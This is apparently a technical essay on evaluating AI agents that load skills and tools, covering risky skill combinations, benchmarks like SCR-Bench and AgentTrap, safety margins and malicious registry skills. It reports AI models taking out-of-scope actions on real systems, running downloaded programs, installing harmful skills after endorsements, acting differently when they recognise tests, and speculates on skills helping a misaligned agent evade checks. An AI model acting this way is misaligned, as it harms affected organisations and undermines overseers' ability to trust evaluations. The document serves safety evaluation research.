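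The program flagged 22.25% of all pairs before anyone checked its work. The audit confirmed 18.2% of the flags, and one pair can have several flags. Neither figure is the share of pairs that are risky.

Multiplying the two gives 4.05% of pairs, on the assumption that a flagged pair is as likely to be real as a single flag. There is also a way to get an upper figure without that assumption. The 47,075 flagged pairs had 78,878 flags between them, and 18.2% of that is about 14,400. Every risky pair has at least one real flag, so there can't be more than about 14,400 risky pairs, or 6.8% of the total. The share could also be below 4.05% if the real flags are concentrated in a few pairs. All of these figures depend on the 18.2% estimate, which is fairly uncertain, as the results for some of the combinations show:

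| Forbidden combination | Pairs flagged | Flags judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data | 33,708 | 2 of 20 |
| Read environment settings, send data | 17,808 | 5 of 20 |
| Access credentials, send data | 13,568 | 5 of 20 |
| Read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 of 20 |
| Send or fetch data, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 of 20 |

The combination in the office assistant example, reading files and sending data, accounts for 43% of all flags, but its estimated rate of real cases is based on only two in 20. One more or one fewer would noticeably change the overall estimate. The only human auditor agreed with the two language models in all 159 cases where the models agreed with each other. The models may have been right, or seeing their labels may have influenced the auditor. The audit covered only flagged pairs, so it doesn't measure how many risky pairs the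 program missed.

Even if only 4% of pairs were risky, that would be a lot for someone with many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so a user who picked ten individually safe skills at random would have 1.8 risky pairs on average. But people don't pick skills at random, and many "risky" pairs are just a file reader and a skill that uses the internet, a combination plenty of users want.

### Whether the combination causes the harm

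A risky pair of skills does no harm until an agent uses it. The researchers tested this with a dropper, an attack that downloads a program, saves it and runs it. They gave a Claude model a prompt containing the text of two skills that together made the attack possible, and directly asked it to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 trials and the command to run the program in 36 of them. In a rerun, Opus 4.7 usually stopped after the download and Sonnet 4.6 refused.

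A control experiment casts doubt on whether combining two skills caused the harmful behavior in the Haiku result. The researchers sent the same request to six models from other developers and changed only the skills in the prompt. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills, 11 with the risky pair, 12 with an unrelated pair, and 11 or 12 with just one skill from the risky pair. So the risky pair didn't make these models more willing to comply. The explicit request and each model's own tendencies explain the results better.

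The control is limited because it didn't include Haiku and its six models had no tools, so the researchers could score only what the models wrote. The models' behavior also varied with how the researchers presented the capabilities. In separate trials that covered three kinds of attack and described the capabilities abstractly, Sonnet 4.6 made forbidden tool calls in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku in 4. When given the text of real skills, Sonnet made none in 80 trials.

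A combination of skills might still make harm possible, even if it doesn't make an agent more willing to cause it. But these trials couldn't show that either. In the Claude trials, the harness let the model run any shell command without asking permission, and a model with a shell can download and run a program without any skills. By contrast, the office assistant's harness provides no route to the shared drive or the network except through its two skills, so together they enable it to leak the payroll.

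Combining modules creates danger when each one gives the agent access it would otherwise lack. In that case, isolating the modules from one another at runtime could remove the danger. An agent with an unrestricted shell can already produce most forbidden combinations before it loads any skills, so the number of risky pairs is a poor measure of how much danger the skills add.

### What one skill passes to another

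SkillReact treats a skill as a bundle of capabilities. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead studies what passes from one skill to the next through the agent's context. Its benchmark, SCR-Bench, covers three mechanisms: capability flow, trust transfer and authorization confusion. Trials run in simulated environments and count as harmful only if the agent takes the harmful action or makes the harmful decision, not if it just describes one.

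In capability flow, one skill finds a target and another acts on it. For example, one skill might list sensitive files and another might change who can open them. Xie and colleagues built 150 such pairs and ran each five times per condition on nine models. The harmful outcome occurred in 0% of trials with only the finding skill, 1.4% with only the acting skill and 33.6% with both. The rate rose only to 35.9% when the prompt told the agent to use the two skills together, so the models that linked the skills mostly didn't need to be told.

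The near-zero rates for single skills are less informative than they look, because a trial counted as harmful only if the acting skill changed the target that the finding skill had found, and one skill alone could hardly ever meet that condition. The differences between models are more useful. With both skills and no explicit instruction to link them, DeepSeek-V4 produced the harmful outcome in 91.5% of trials and MiniMax-M2.7 in 75.5%, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.4, 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.5. All nine models had access to the same skills, so these differences must come from how the models behave.

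Trust transfer happens when one skill's approval makes a later action seem legitimate. In these trials, the agent could install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. Five models installed it in 1.1% of trials on average without an endorsement, and in 83.9% after a security-review skill had endorsed it. Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate after the endorsement, at 25.2%, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, installed it every time.

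The effect is very large, but it isn't a clear case of two safe modules becoming unsafe together, because the skill on offer was itself harmful and the review skill wrongly approved it. A good check of either skill could have prevented the harm. The result is better evidence that agents trust a module's conclusions too readily, which is a problem for any company that uses one skill to approve others.

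Authorization confusion is the mistake of treating advice or findings as permission. An employee asks the office assistant to send a customer list to a supplier, say, and a compliance skill reports that the request "appears documented". The assistant then sends the list as if a manager had approved it. Xie and colleagues tested ten models on 118 decisions in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources, and varied what the model received beforehand. They could use plain findings from another skill in only 52 of the cases, for which they report separate averages:

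| What the model received first | Risky approvals, all 118 cases | Risky approvals, 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 15.7% | 14.6% |
| A description of the task | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| Plain findings from another skill | Not reported | 18.4% |
| Stronger advice from another skill | 34.0% | 39.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that risky approvals rose by 71.8%. That figure compares the first two rows, where no skill passes anything to another. A description of the task alone produced most of the increase. Plain findings from another skill led to far fewer risky approvals than the description, and only slightly more than unrelated text. Stronger advice led to a higher rate than the description, by about 7 points across all cases and 4.5 points in the smaller set. So there is some evidence that one skill's advice can be mistaken for permission, but the effect is much smaller than the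 abstract suggests.

These mechanisms also show the limits of the closure model. An agent that can install a skill can do so whether or not a review skill has endorsed it, so the closure is the same in both cases. The endorsement changes only how likely the agent is to try. A check based on capabilities would therefore miss trust transfer and authorization confusion unless it forbade the risky action altogether.

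### Too many combinations to test

If separate checks aren't enough, the obvious alternative is to test modules together. Suppose a library holds 200 modules and a task loads five of them. The number of possible loaded sets is

200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 2,535,650,040

Testing every set of five modules once, at one minute per set, would take about 4,800 years. Adding one more module to the library creates another 65 million sets. If the order of use matters, as it does when one skill's output feeds into another, each set has 120 possible orders.

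Testing a random sample of module sets can easily miss an unsafe combination. A sample of 1,000 sets has about a 40% chance of including any particular pair of modules together, and less than a 1% chance of including any particular three. Even if a set includes the unsafe combination, the test may not reveal the problem, because the agent may never open those skills.

Checking only the 19,900 pairs among 200 modules is much more manageable, taking two weeks at a minute each, but it misses dangers that need three modules. Suppose a company's payroll file is encrypted, and its assistant has separate skills for reading files from the company drive, decrypting them and sending data outside the company. With reading and decrypting, the assistant can let staff view the payroll inside the company. With reading and sending, it can release only the encrypted file, and with decrypting and sending,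 it can't access the drive. Every pair passes, but the assistant can leak the payroll when it has all three skills. SkillReact couldn't detect a case like this, because every three-capability combination it forbids contains a two-capability combination it also forbids. It therefore flags a group of skills only if it would already flag a single skill or a pair within the group.

Xie and colleagues offer a rough formula for how risk grows with longer chains of skills. If there are N possible chains and each has an average chance r of being followed and causing harm, then the chance of at least one harmful chain is

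R = 1 − (1 − r)^N

With 200 modules, there are 39,800 ordered chains of two different modules, so even r = 0.0001 gives R = 98%. But r can't stay constant as the library grows, because an agent follows only a few chains in any one task, and the average chance of following each one has to fall as the number of chains rises. The formula is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in a particular task, though it is useful as a warning about how many chains there are.

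Calculating from the modules' capabilities can avoid most of this work. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so if the closure of all 200 modules contains nothing forbidden, none of the 2.5 billion smaller sets needs a separate check. A library with no way to send data out might well pass this test, but a general-purpose one almost certainly wouldn't. Its owner would then want a list of the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one capability is removed.

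Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is on that list is coNP-complete, which would mean that no known method is practical for large sets. That seems to be another mistake. The check takes one fast closure calculation for the whole set and another with each capability left out in turn. Finding every minimal unsafe set is hard, because there can be exponentially many.

Coarse labels shrink the problem further. SkillReact has only eight capability labels, so any group of skills, however large, has one of 2⁸ = 256 possible profiles. Its program can compare a new skill with everything a user has installed in less than a millisecond. But the labels ignore important differences. For example, reading the payroll and reading the lunch menu both count as reading files. Trust transfer and authorization confusion have no equivalent shortcut, because they depend on the wording of one skill's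 output and on how a particular model responds to it. Testers have to run the agent to detect them.

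## What tests of the base model show about the composed system

AI companies usually test a new model before release, in one or two harnesses and with a limited set of tools. Customers then load modules that the testers never had. How well the test results still apply depends on the conclusion drawn from them, because loading a module has a quite different effect on the conclusion that a model can do something than on the conclusion that it can't or tends not to.

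Let c(M, L) be the success rate of base model M on a fixed set of tasks when the agent has the set L of skills and tools loaded, with the harness and environment unchanged. Testers measure c(M, L₀), where L₀ is the set they loaded for the test. L₀ can be empty, but it often includes general tools such as a shell or a web browser.

### Claims that an agent can do something

If testers find that an agent with L₀ can break into a certain kind of server, that finding stays true whatever people install later, because anyone allowed to run the agent with L₀ can still run it that way. The best success rate over all permitted loaded sets is therefore at least c(M, L₀), and a developer who gets a positive result on a dangerous task can act on it without testing any modules.

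Abilities that protect people are different, because the company needs them to hold for every loaded set that employees use. It therefore cares about the lowest success rate across those sets. If the office assistant spots 95% of fake invoices when it has only the file reader, that rate, c(M, L₀), is only an upper limit on the lowest rate. Modules can lower the rate, as curated skills seem to have done on some SkillsBench tasks, so testers need to repeat tests of protective abilities with the modules people use.

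### Claims that an agent cannot do something

A claim that an agent can't do something dangerous has to cover every loaded set that the agent might have. Let P be the collection of all permitted loaded sets, and let τ be the success rate at which the developer would consider the agent dangerous. The claim is

max c(M, L) < τ, taking the maximum over all L in P

Testers have measured only one of these values. If U_max is the largest uplift that any permitted set gives over L₀, the claim becomes

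c(M, L₀) + U_max < τ

A safety margin is the number a developer uses in place of U_max. It is large enough only if it is at least U_max.

For example, suppose a developer decides that an agent needs extra safeguards once it can complete 50% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The harness permits five loaded sets. The developer has tested only the empty one, but the true success rates are as follows:

| Loaded set | Success rate | Uplift (points) |
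|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| Report-writing guide | 18% | −2 |
| Network scanner | 30% | 10 |
| Database of known flaws | 32% | 12 |
| Scanner and database | 62% | 42 |

The right margin is 42 points, because loading the scanner and the database together raises the agent's score from 20% to 62% of the tasks. With that margin, the agent would have to score below 8% without modules to stay below the threshold. A developer who instead used the average uplift of the four untested sets, 15.5 points, would estimate a score of 35.5% and wrongly conclude that the agent was safely below the threshold.

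The measured score is also uncertain. With 20 successes on 100 tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit is about 27%, and a careful developer would add the margin to that limit instead of to the measured 20%. With a 42-point margin, the agent would pass only if it completed at most three of the 100 tasks without modules.

Skills can also help far more with one kind of task than they do on average, as curated skills did with an intrusion-detection task on SkillsBench. If the concern is a specific act, such as shutting down a hospital's network, the margin has to be measured on tasks that closely resemble it and on the model in question, since the same skills helped some models several times as much as others.

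U_max depends on which sets are in P. If the harness accepts only modules on a fixed list, U_max has a definite value, even if nobody can test every combination. If users can install anything from a public registry, P grows with every upload. U_max can then rise but can't fall unless someone removes modules, so a margin that is large enough now may later be too small. An agent that writes its own skills also enlarges P, even without uploads.

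### What a random sample of loaded sets can show

Nobody can test all 2.5 billion sets of five from a library of 200 modules, so testers might draw sets at random instead. Suppose they draw 300, run the agent once with each and see no unsafe behaviour. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 clean runs would be (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean runs is about 3/n. A company running millions of tasks might want a limit of 0.01%, which would take about 30,000 clean runs.

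This limit applies to the average over the sets that testers might have drawn, so it allows many unsafe sets. In the library of 200 modules, 25 million sets could fail every time and the average would still be 1%. The average could also be 1% if 250 million sets each failed one run in ten.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the testers sampled from. Suppose two modules are unsafe together, and both appear in 0.05% of random sets of five. Then 300 draws have a 14% chance of including the pair. But employees may need both modules on 2% of their real tasks. If the testers sampled 300 tasks from records of actual use and loaded the modules used in each, they would have a 99.8% chance of including the pair. Sampling from use is better for estimating how often accidents will happen. It still leaves out modules that nobody has published yet, and it is little help in estimating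 the risk from an attacker, who would choose the unsafe pair on purpose.

### Claims that an agent tends not to do something

An agent's tendencies depend on more than its abilities. Loading tools can lower refusal rates, as described earlier. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how the environment also affects an agent's behavior.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, its standard practice at the time, and ran the tests without the cyber safeguards that come with the general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. That rate applies to Mythos 5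 with an open network and no safeguards, and doesn't show how often the same weights would act this way in a product with safeguards. A test on a closed network could have recorded attempts to reach outside systems, but it couldn't have shown what the model would do once it reached them.

In the other incidents, the testers were wrong about which system they were testing. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard these cases were to find. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three, but it missed some transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts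 and found no others of similar or worse severity. The undocumented difference here was in the environment, but a module missing from the record would also lead testers to attribute a result to a system they hadn't tested.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which a judge model scored transcripts from 1 to 10 using readings of the model's internal states. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic's system card gives little information about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. If the model is more careful in tests, its measured caution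 is too high. A workspace with invented accounts and three modules may also be easier to recognise as a test than an employee's computer with years of files and a hundred installed skills. This is a guess, but testers could check it by running the same requests in both.

### Separating the model, the harness and the environment

*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for finding which part of a composed system is at fault when an agent does something unsafe. It has 91 tasks in which an installed skill contains an attack and 50 similar tasks with harmless skills. The user's request is always ordinary. In one type of attack, a helper script does the requested job but also reads secrets or changes settings. Ten of the malicious tasks use widely downloaded skills from the ClawHub registry, and the researchers made the other 81 by adding attacks to popular harmless skills.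 The benchmark uses stand-ins such as fake credentials and inactive web addresses to prevent real damage.

The researchers ran six of the models both as a "plain agent", with a minimal set of tools, and in a full harness such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. The benchmark's own software carried out the commands in both cases, so the tasks, skills, sandbox and scoring stayed the same. A run counted as blocked only if the agent reached the attack and then explicitly refused it, stopped, or contained it.

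The last column of this table, calculated from the published counts, gives blocked attacks as a share of all attacks that either succeeded or were blocked.

| Model | Harness | Attack succeeded | Attack blocked | Neither, or unclear | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain agent | 43 | 0 | 48 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 | 3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain agent | 55 | 0 | 36 | 0% |
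| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku | Plain agent | 27 | 1 | 63 | 4% |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain agent | 17 | 30 | 44 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 | 63% |

(The table leaves out a third harness, OpenClaw. It worked unreliably with the tested models, and its published counts add up to 100 for 91 tasks.)

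Zhuang and colleagues correctly conclude that no single security score can describe a model without its harness and environment. Their counts also suggest that the harness mostly affected how often these agents reached an attack, while the model's tendency to block one stayed about the same. GPT-5.4-mini blocked almost no attacks in either setting, and more attacks succeeded in Codex CLI because the agent reached the attack in 66 tasks instead of 43. For Sonnet 4.6, successful and blocked attacks both nearly doubled in Claude Code, so the share it blocked barely changed.

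This reading is tentative because different tasks reached the attack in each setting, so the shares aren't directly comparable. In some of the runs in the "neither" column, the agent may have silently skipped the malicious step, which would be a form of caution. Claude Haiku's rise from 27 to 72 is especially hard to interpret because 56 of its plain-agent runs were inconclusive. The researchers describe the benchmark as diagnostic, not causal.

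Sonnet 4.6 wrongly refused 5 of the 50 harmless tasks as a plain agent and none in Claude Code, so the additional attacks it blocked don't appear to result from refusing more tasks in general.

To test how the user's environment affects the agent's safety, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code the standing instructions and memory file of an imaginary solo developer. With these files, it blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, which they call a material change. But successful attacks also fell, from 33 to 31, and the share blocked, among attacks that were either blocked or successful, stayed at 63%. A difference of four tasks in 91 could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence that the files made the agent less safe. Other files might well have a larger effect.

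### How much of a base-model result carries over

Good elicitation makes a test of the base model more informative, because it leaves less for modules to add. If testers have supplied a shell, internet access and carefully written prompts, U_max should be smaller. In the ALFWorld experiment, the same skills added much less when the baseline prompt was better.

But general tools don't replace specific knowledge. Agents on SkillsBench could already run code, but they still needed a skill to find the right statistical method for the flood-risk task. Testers who don't know what knowledge an agent lacks can't easily elicit the ability that depends on it. Strong elicitation is therefore a reason for developers to reduce the margin, but not to remove it.

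The other reason to trust tests of the base model is that models have stable dispositions. Xie and colleagues found very large differences in harmful outcomes between models with the same pairs of skills. Differences that large will probably persist through many changes of module. The AgentTrap counts fit this view, since Sonnet 4.6 blocked far more of the attacks it reached than the other models did in every setting.

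But the drop in refusals from chat to tool use shows that some tendencies don't carry over, and on SkillSafetyBench GLM-5.1's rate of unsafe behaviour depended heavily on the harness. These results are compatible if tendencies carry over better between similar settings. To learn how cautious an agent will be, a developer should at least test it with tools, and preferably in the harness that customers will use.

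Tests of the base model can also rank models in the wrong order. As a plain agent, GPT-5.4-mini looked safer than GPT-5.3 Codex, with 43 successful attacks compared with 55. In Codex CLI it looked less safe, with 64 compared with 54. A company that planned to use Codex CLI and chose a model from the plain-agent results would have picked the worse one. Both models did badly in both settings, so the plain-agent results still supported what is arguably the most important decision, which was not to trust either model with unreviewed skills. Such tests are useful in this way when the gap between models is large or a model is far from the threshold, but not in the close cases that developers often face when deciding whether to add safeguards.

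### When the weights change during use

Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the harder problem of evaluating a system that updates its weights in use, rather than only loading skills. At present, developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so an evaluation stays valid until the next version. The article imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it might learn about software exploits from legitimate security researchers and refuse less often because most people who object to a refusal turn out to have a good reason. It might also learn to recognise evaluations. The original test report would then no longer describe the deployed model, even though nobody had attacked it or released a new version.

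Testing such a system continuously isn't a full solution, because the model may learn from the tests. Oxford AIGI's suggestions include logging what a system has learned and limiting how far it may drift from its tested state.

The article explicitly leaves out systems that only retrieve documents or remember past chats, so it applies to skills by analogy at most. A skill can change an agent's behaviour more abruptly than CodeBot's gradual learning, but the change is easier to see and undo because someone can read the file, delete it and run the original system again. A weight adapter is harder to read, but it can also be removed if the base weights are frozen. Libraries of skills that the agent writes itself are the closest match to CodeBot, because each session can change the next and a deleted rule can come back.

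The analogy fails for one of the article's more promising ideas, which is to check the model's internals to see whether the mechanisms that produce refusals have survived an update. Such a check would always pass after an agent loads a skill, because the weights don't change. It would miss a drop in refusals like the one Rodríguez and colleagues found when models had tools. For skills, testers would also need to examine what the mechanisms do when the new text is in the context.

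### Tests designed for changing modules

Paired runs can also show whether two modules reinforce each other. Testers can run the same tasks with neither module, with each alone and with both. In the hacking example, the rates are 20%, 30%, 32% and 62%. If the two uplifts were only added together, the agent with both modules would score 42%. The other 20 points come from the combination, and testers would miss them if they only tried one module at a time.

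Testers cannot do paired runs for every module an attacker might write, so they can pay experts to write the most helpful modules they can for a dangerous task, without including answers to the test. Automated methods such as Skill∞ could add more modules. The largest uplift from any of these modules is a lower limit on U_max. How close that limit is to U_max depends on the effort put into the modules, so a test report should state how long the experts worked and whether scores were still rising when they stopped. If the last revision added eight points, another could well add more.

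Held-out modules help to check whether a margin is large enough. The testers set some modules aside, choose the margin from the rest and then see whether any of the held-out modules exceeds it. A simple calculation shows why the largest uplift seen so far is usually too small a margin. Suppose testers have measured n modules and k new ones arrive from the same source. If all n + k are equally likely to have the largest uplift, the chance that one of the new modules sets a record is

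k / (n + k)

With 50 measured modules and 50 new ones, the chance of a new record is 50%. It falls to 5% if the testers have measured 950. Real modules tend to improve over time, which makes a new record more likely than these figures suggest. The formula also doesn't predict how large the record will be, so a developer has to judge how much room to leave above the largest observed uplift.

Tests of propensity should include ordinary modules among those held out. An agent that has learned to resist the attacks its developers used in training may still become less careful after loading a routine household or finance skill.

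### Test conditions in recent system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is available to the public and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted users can access it directly. Anthropic assessed overall risk using Mythos 5.1, which is the better choice for claims about what the model can't do, because stricter safeguards could hide an ability the model has.

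Anthropic concludes in the card that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic holds the judgement about experts "with some uncertainty", and that judgement depends on which modules people could add, because it is about what the model cannot do. Anthropic also mentions "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1, which means that it set its cybersecurity filters to block more borderline requests, including some harmless ones. Stricter filters can reduce misuse, but they don't measure how far the underlying model is from a threshold.

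The card for the next version shows more clearly how tools affect a test. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's account of a trial in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Most participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

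The teams also had significant operational problems, which the card attributes to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's capability. If so, the trial measured one composed system, and the same model with better tools might have scored higher. It is much less clear that the model would have crossed the threshold, because better tools could remove delays and failed commands but wouldn't obviously correct its poor judgement about which ideas are new. The most useful follow-up would be to repeat the trial with the tool problems fixed.

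Mowshowitz agrees that the model fell short of the higher threshold but wants to know what result would have crossed it. Without a value for τ, nobody can work out the safety margin that a test result leaves for capability added by modules. A system card that claims a model can't do something needs to give the threshold, the contents of L₀ and the effort that testers put into improving on L₀.

### METR's agreement and what modules could unsettle

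Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without being noticed. It then makes claims about the models' alignment and the measures that would limit the damage if alignment failed. One limitation the report lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

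METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

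METR's agreement therefore rests mostly on a claim about what the models can't do, which is the kind of claim that modules can most easily undermine. Anthropic's own staff could write such modules. A skill that explains the company's internal systems would help an agent do legitimate work, but it could also show a misaligned agent where checks are weak. An agent that saves notes or skills for later could continue a plan that it couldn't finish in one session. These are possibilities, not findings. Written instructions probably can't give a model the general judgement it lacks, and a skill that helps an agent hide its actions is itself a file that someone can find.

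Testers are struggling to measure the models even without extra modules, so it is also unclear how much room there is for uplift. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from the results. The model still made mistakes with subtle instructions and sometimes chose poor measures of success, and METR thought it likely couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For an early version of the preceding model, Claude Mythos Preview, The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The time horizon is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities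 are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If c(M, L₀) has no reliable upper limit, then c(M, L₀) + U_max has none either, however carefully the developer chooses the margin.

The margin for uplift before a model crosses a risk threshold is probably shrinking as well. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. A module that adds ten points would take a model past a threshold five points away, but not one 40 points away.

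Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. Because the model had outgrown most of the tests, an earlier assessment relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR criticised that assessment in its review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and thought the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A survey that small is weak evidence, but the staff were presumably judging the model with the harness and modules they used every day, which a benchmark with fixed tools wouldn't cover. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), several weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without a major incident added to the reviewers' confidence. That record covers many combinations of modules that no tester would have thought to try, but it is limited to the modules available in those weeks and to harm that somebody noticed, so it is weakest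 on covert capabilities.

A more direct check would be to repeat the tests of covert capabilities with the skills, tools and saved notes that Anthropic's internal agents use, and then with skills written by experts to make concealment easier. METR's reason for agreeing would be much stronger if the scores barely moved, but if they rose sharply, the case for low risk would have to rest on the arguments about alignment and monitoring, which the reviewers found less convincing.

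## Checking modules before they are loaded

A company can limit what modules add to an agent by vetting them, which means checking each one before the agent may load it. Suppose an employee finds a skill in a public registry that matches invoices to purchase orders, and asks the IT staff to add it to the office assistant. Thorough vetting has four stages:

1. A program searches the skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. This takes seconds and gives the same answer every time.
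2. A language model reads the whole folder and judges whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose. It might notice an instruction to copy every invoice to an outside address, even if the skill contains no code.
3. An agent uses the skill on trial tasks in a sandbox with invented files and accounts, while software records what the agent does.
4. The staff approve the exact version they checked, and the harness refuses to load any other.

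All four stages check one skill at a time, so they can miss pairs of skills that are dangerous only when combined. The scanners that carry out the first two stages also miss most directives that loosen human oversight.

### What two registry surveys counted

Two surveys of the registries skills.rest and skillsmp.com measured very different things. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,132 skills from December 2025 and found at least one of 14 vulnerability patterns in 26.1% of them. They count malicious, careless and merely risky code as vulnerabilities because their method can't reliably tell these apart. In a smaller sample, the most common pattern was a failure to specify exact versions of the other software a skill needs, which they rate as low severity. They found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of skills and say these strongly suggest malicious intent,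 but they didn't run the skills to check.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, looked for skills that actually did something malicious. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Skills left | Share that proved malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All collected skills | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Fixed rules or GPT-5.2 found a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
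| The skill did something suspicious in a sandbox | 762 | 20.6% |
| Two researchers independently judged it malicious | 157 | 100% |

The 26.1% is more comparable to the 4.4% of skills that advanced to the second row of this table than to the 0.16%. Both studies used 14 patterns on skills from the same registries, a month apart, so the gap between 26.1% and 4.4% probably comes mostly from how broadly each team defined its patterns.

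The 157 malicious skills are a minimum, partly because the sandbox never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. Liu, Chen and colleagues also re-examined 413 of the suspicious skills that the sandbox had cleared. They found that 1.9% were attacks that unfold over several sessions, which suggests roughly 80 more among all the cleared skills. Another 93.2% contained code that waits for a condition that didn't occur during the 60-second test. Some of that code could also be malicious, so the true number could be much higher.

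One actor accounts for 54% of the 157 malicious skills. After the researchers reported all of them, the registries removed 147 within 30 days.

A user's risk depends on how popular malicious skills are, as well as on their share of listings. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026) reports that one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads. Some popularity figures are easy to fake, though. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) reports that the security company Orca found that anyone could inflate a skill's install count on a prominent marketplace.

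### Why most flags are false alarms

When malicious skills are rare, even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of skills that are malicious, s the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags (its sensitivity), and f the share of harmless skills that it flags (its false-positive rate). The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is

P(malicious | flagged) = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

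On the second survey's figures, a scanner with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would flag 141 of the 157 malicious skills and 4,911 of the 98,223 others. Only 2.8% of its 5,052 flags would be correct. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, people spent 15–30 minutes on each skill they labelled by hand. At that speed, reviewing all the flags would take about 1,300 to 2,500 hours.

Whether this matters depends on who is using the scanner. The company can reject a flagged invoice skill and choose another, so a false alarm does it little harm. A clean result is also useful, because it lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1 in 627 to about 1 in 5,900. False alarms are a bigger problem for a registry, because rejecting every flagged skill would shut out thousands of honest authors.

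This scanner would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14% for half of its flags to be right. Requiring two scanners to agree would help a lot if their errors were independent, because 34% of the skills flagged by both would then be malicious. But real scanners often make the same mistakes. For example, a legitimate tool for testing passwords reads passwords, and any scanner that looks for password access may flag it.

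Published precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be much higher than precision on a real registry, because test sets contain a larger share of bad skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues report 86.7% precision on 200 skills, of which 63 had a vulnerability. Their method wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, a false-positive rate of 5.8%. If it had the same error rates when looking for malicious skills, and these were as common as in the second survey, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

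### Trial runs in a sandbox

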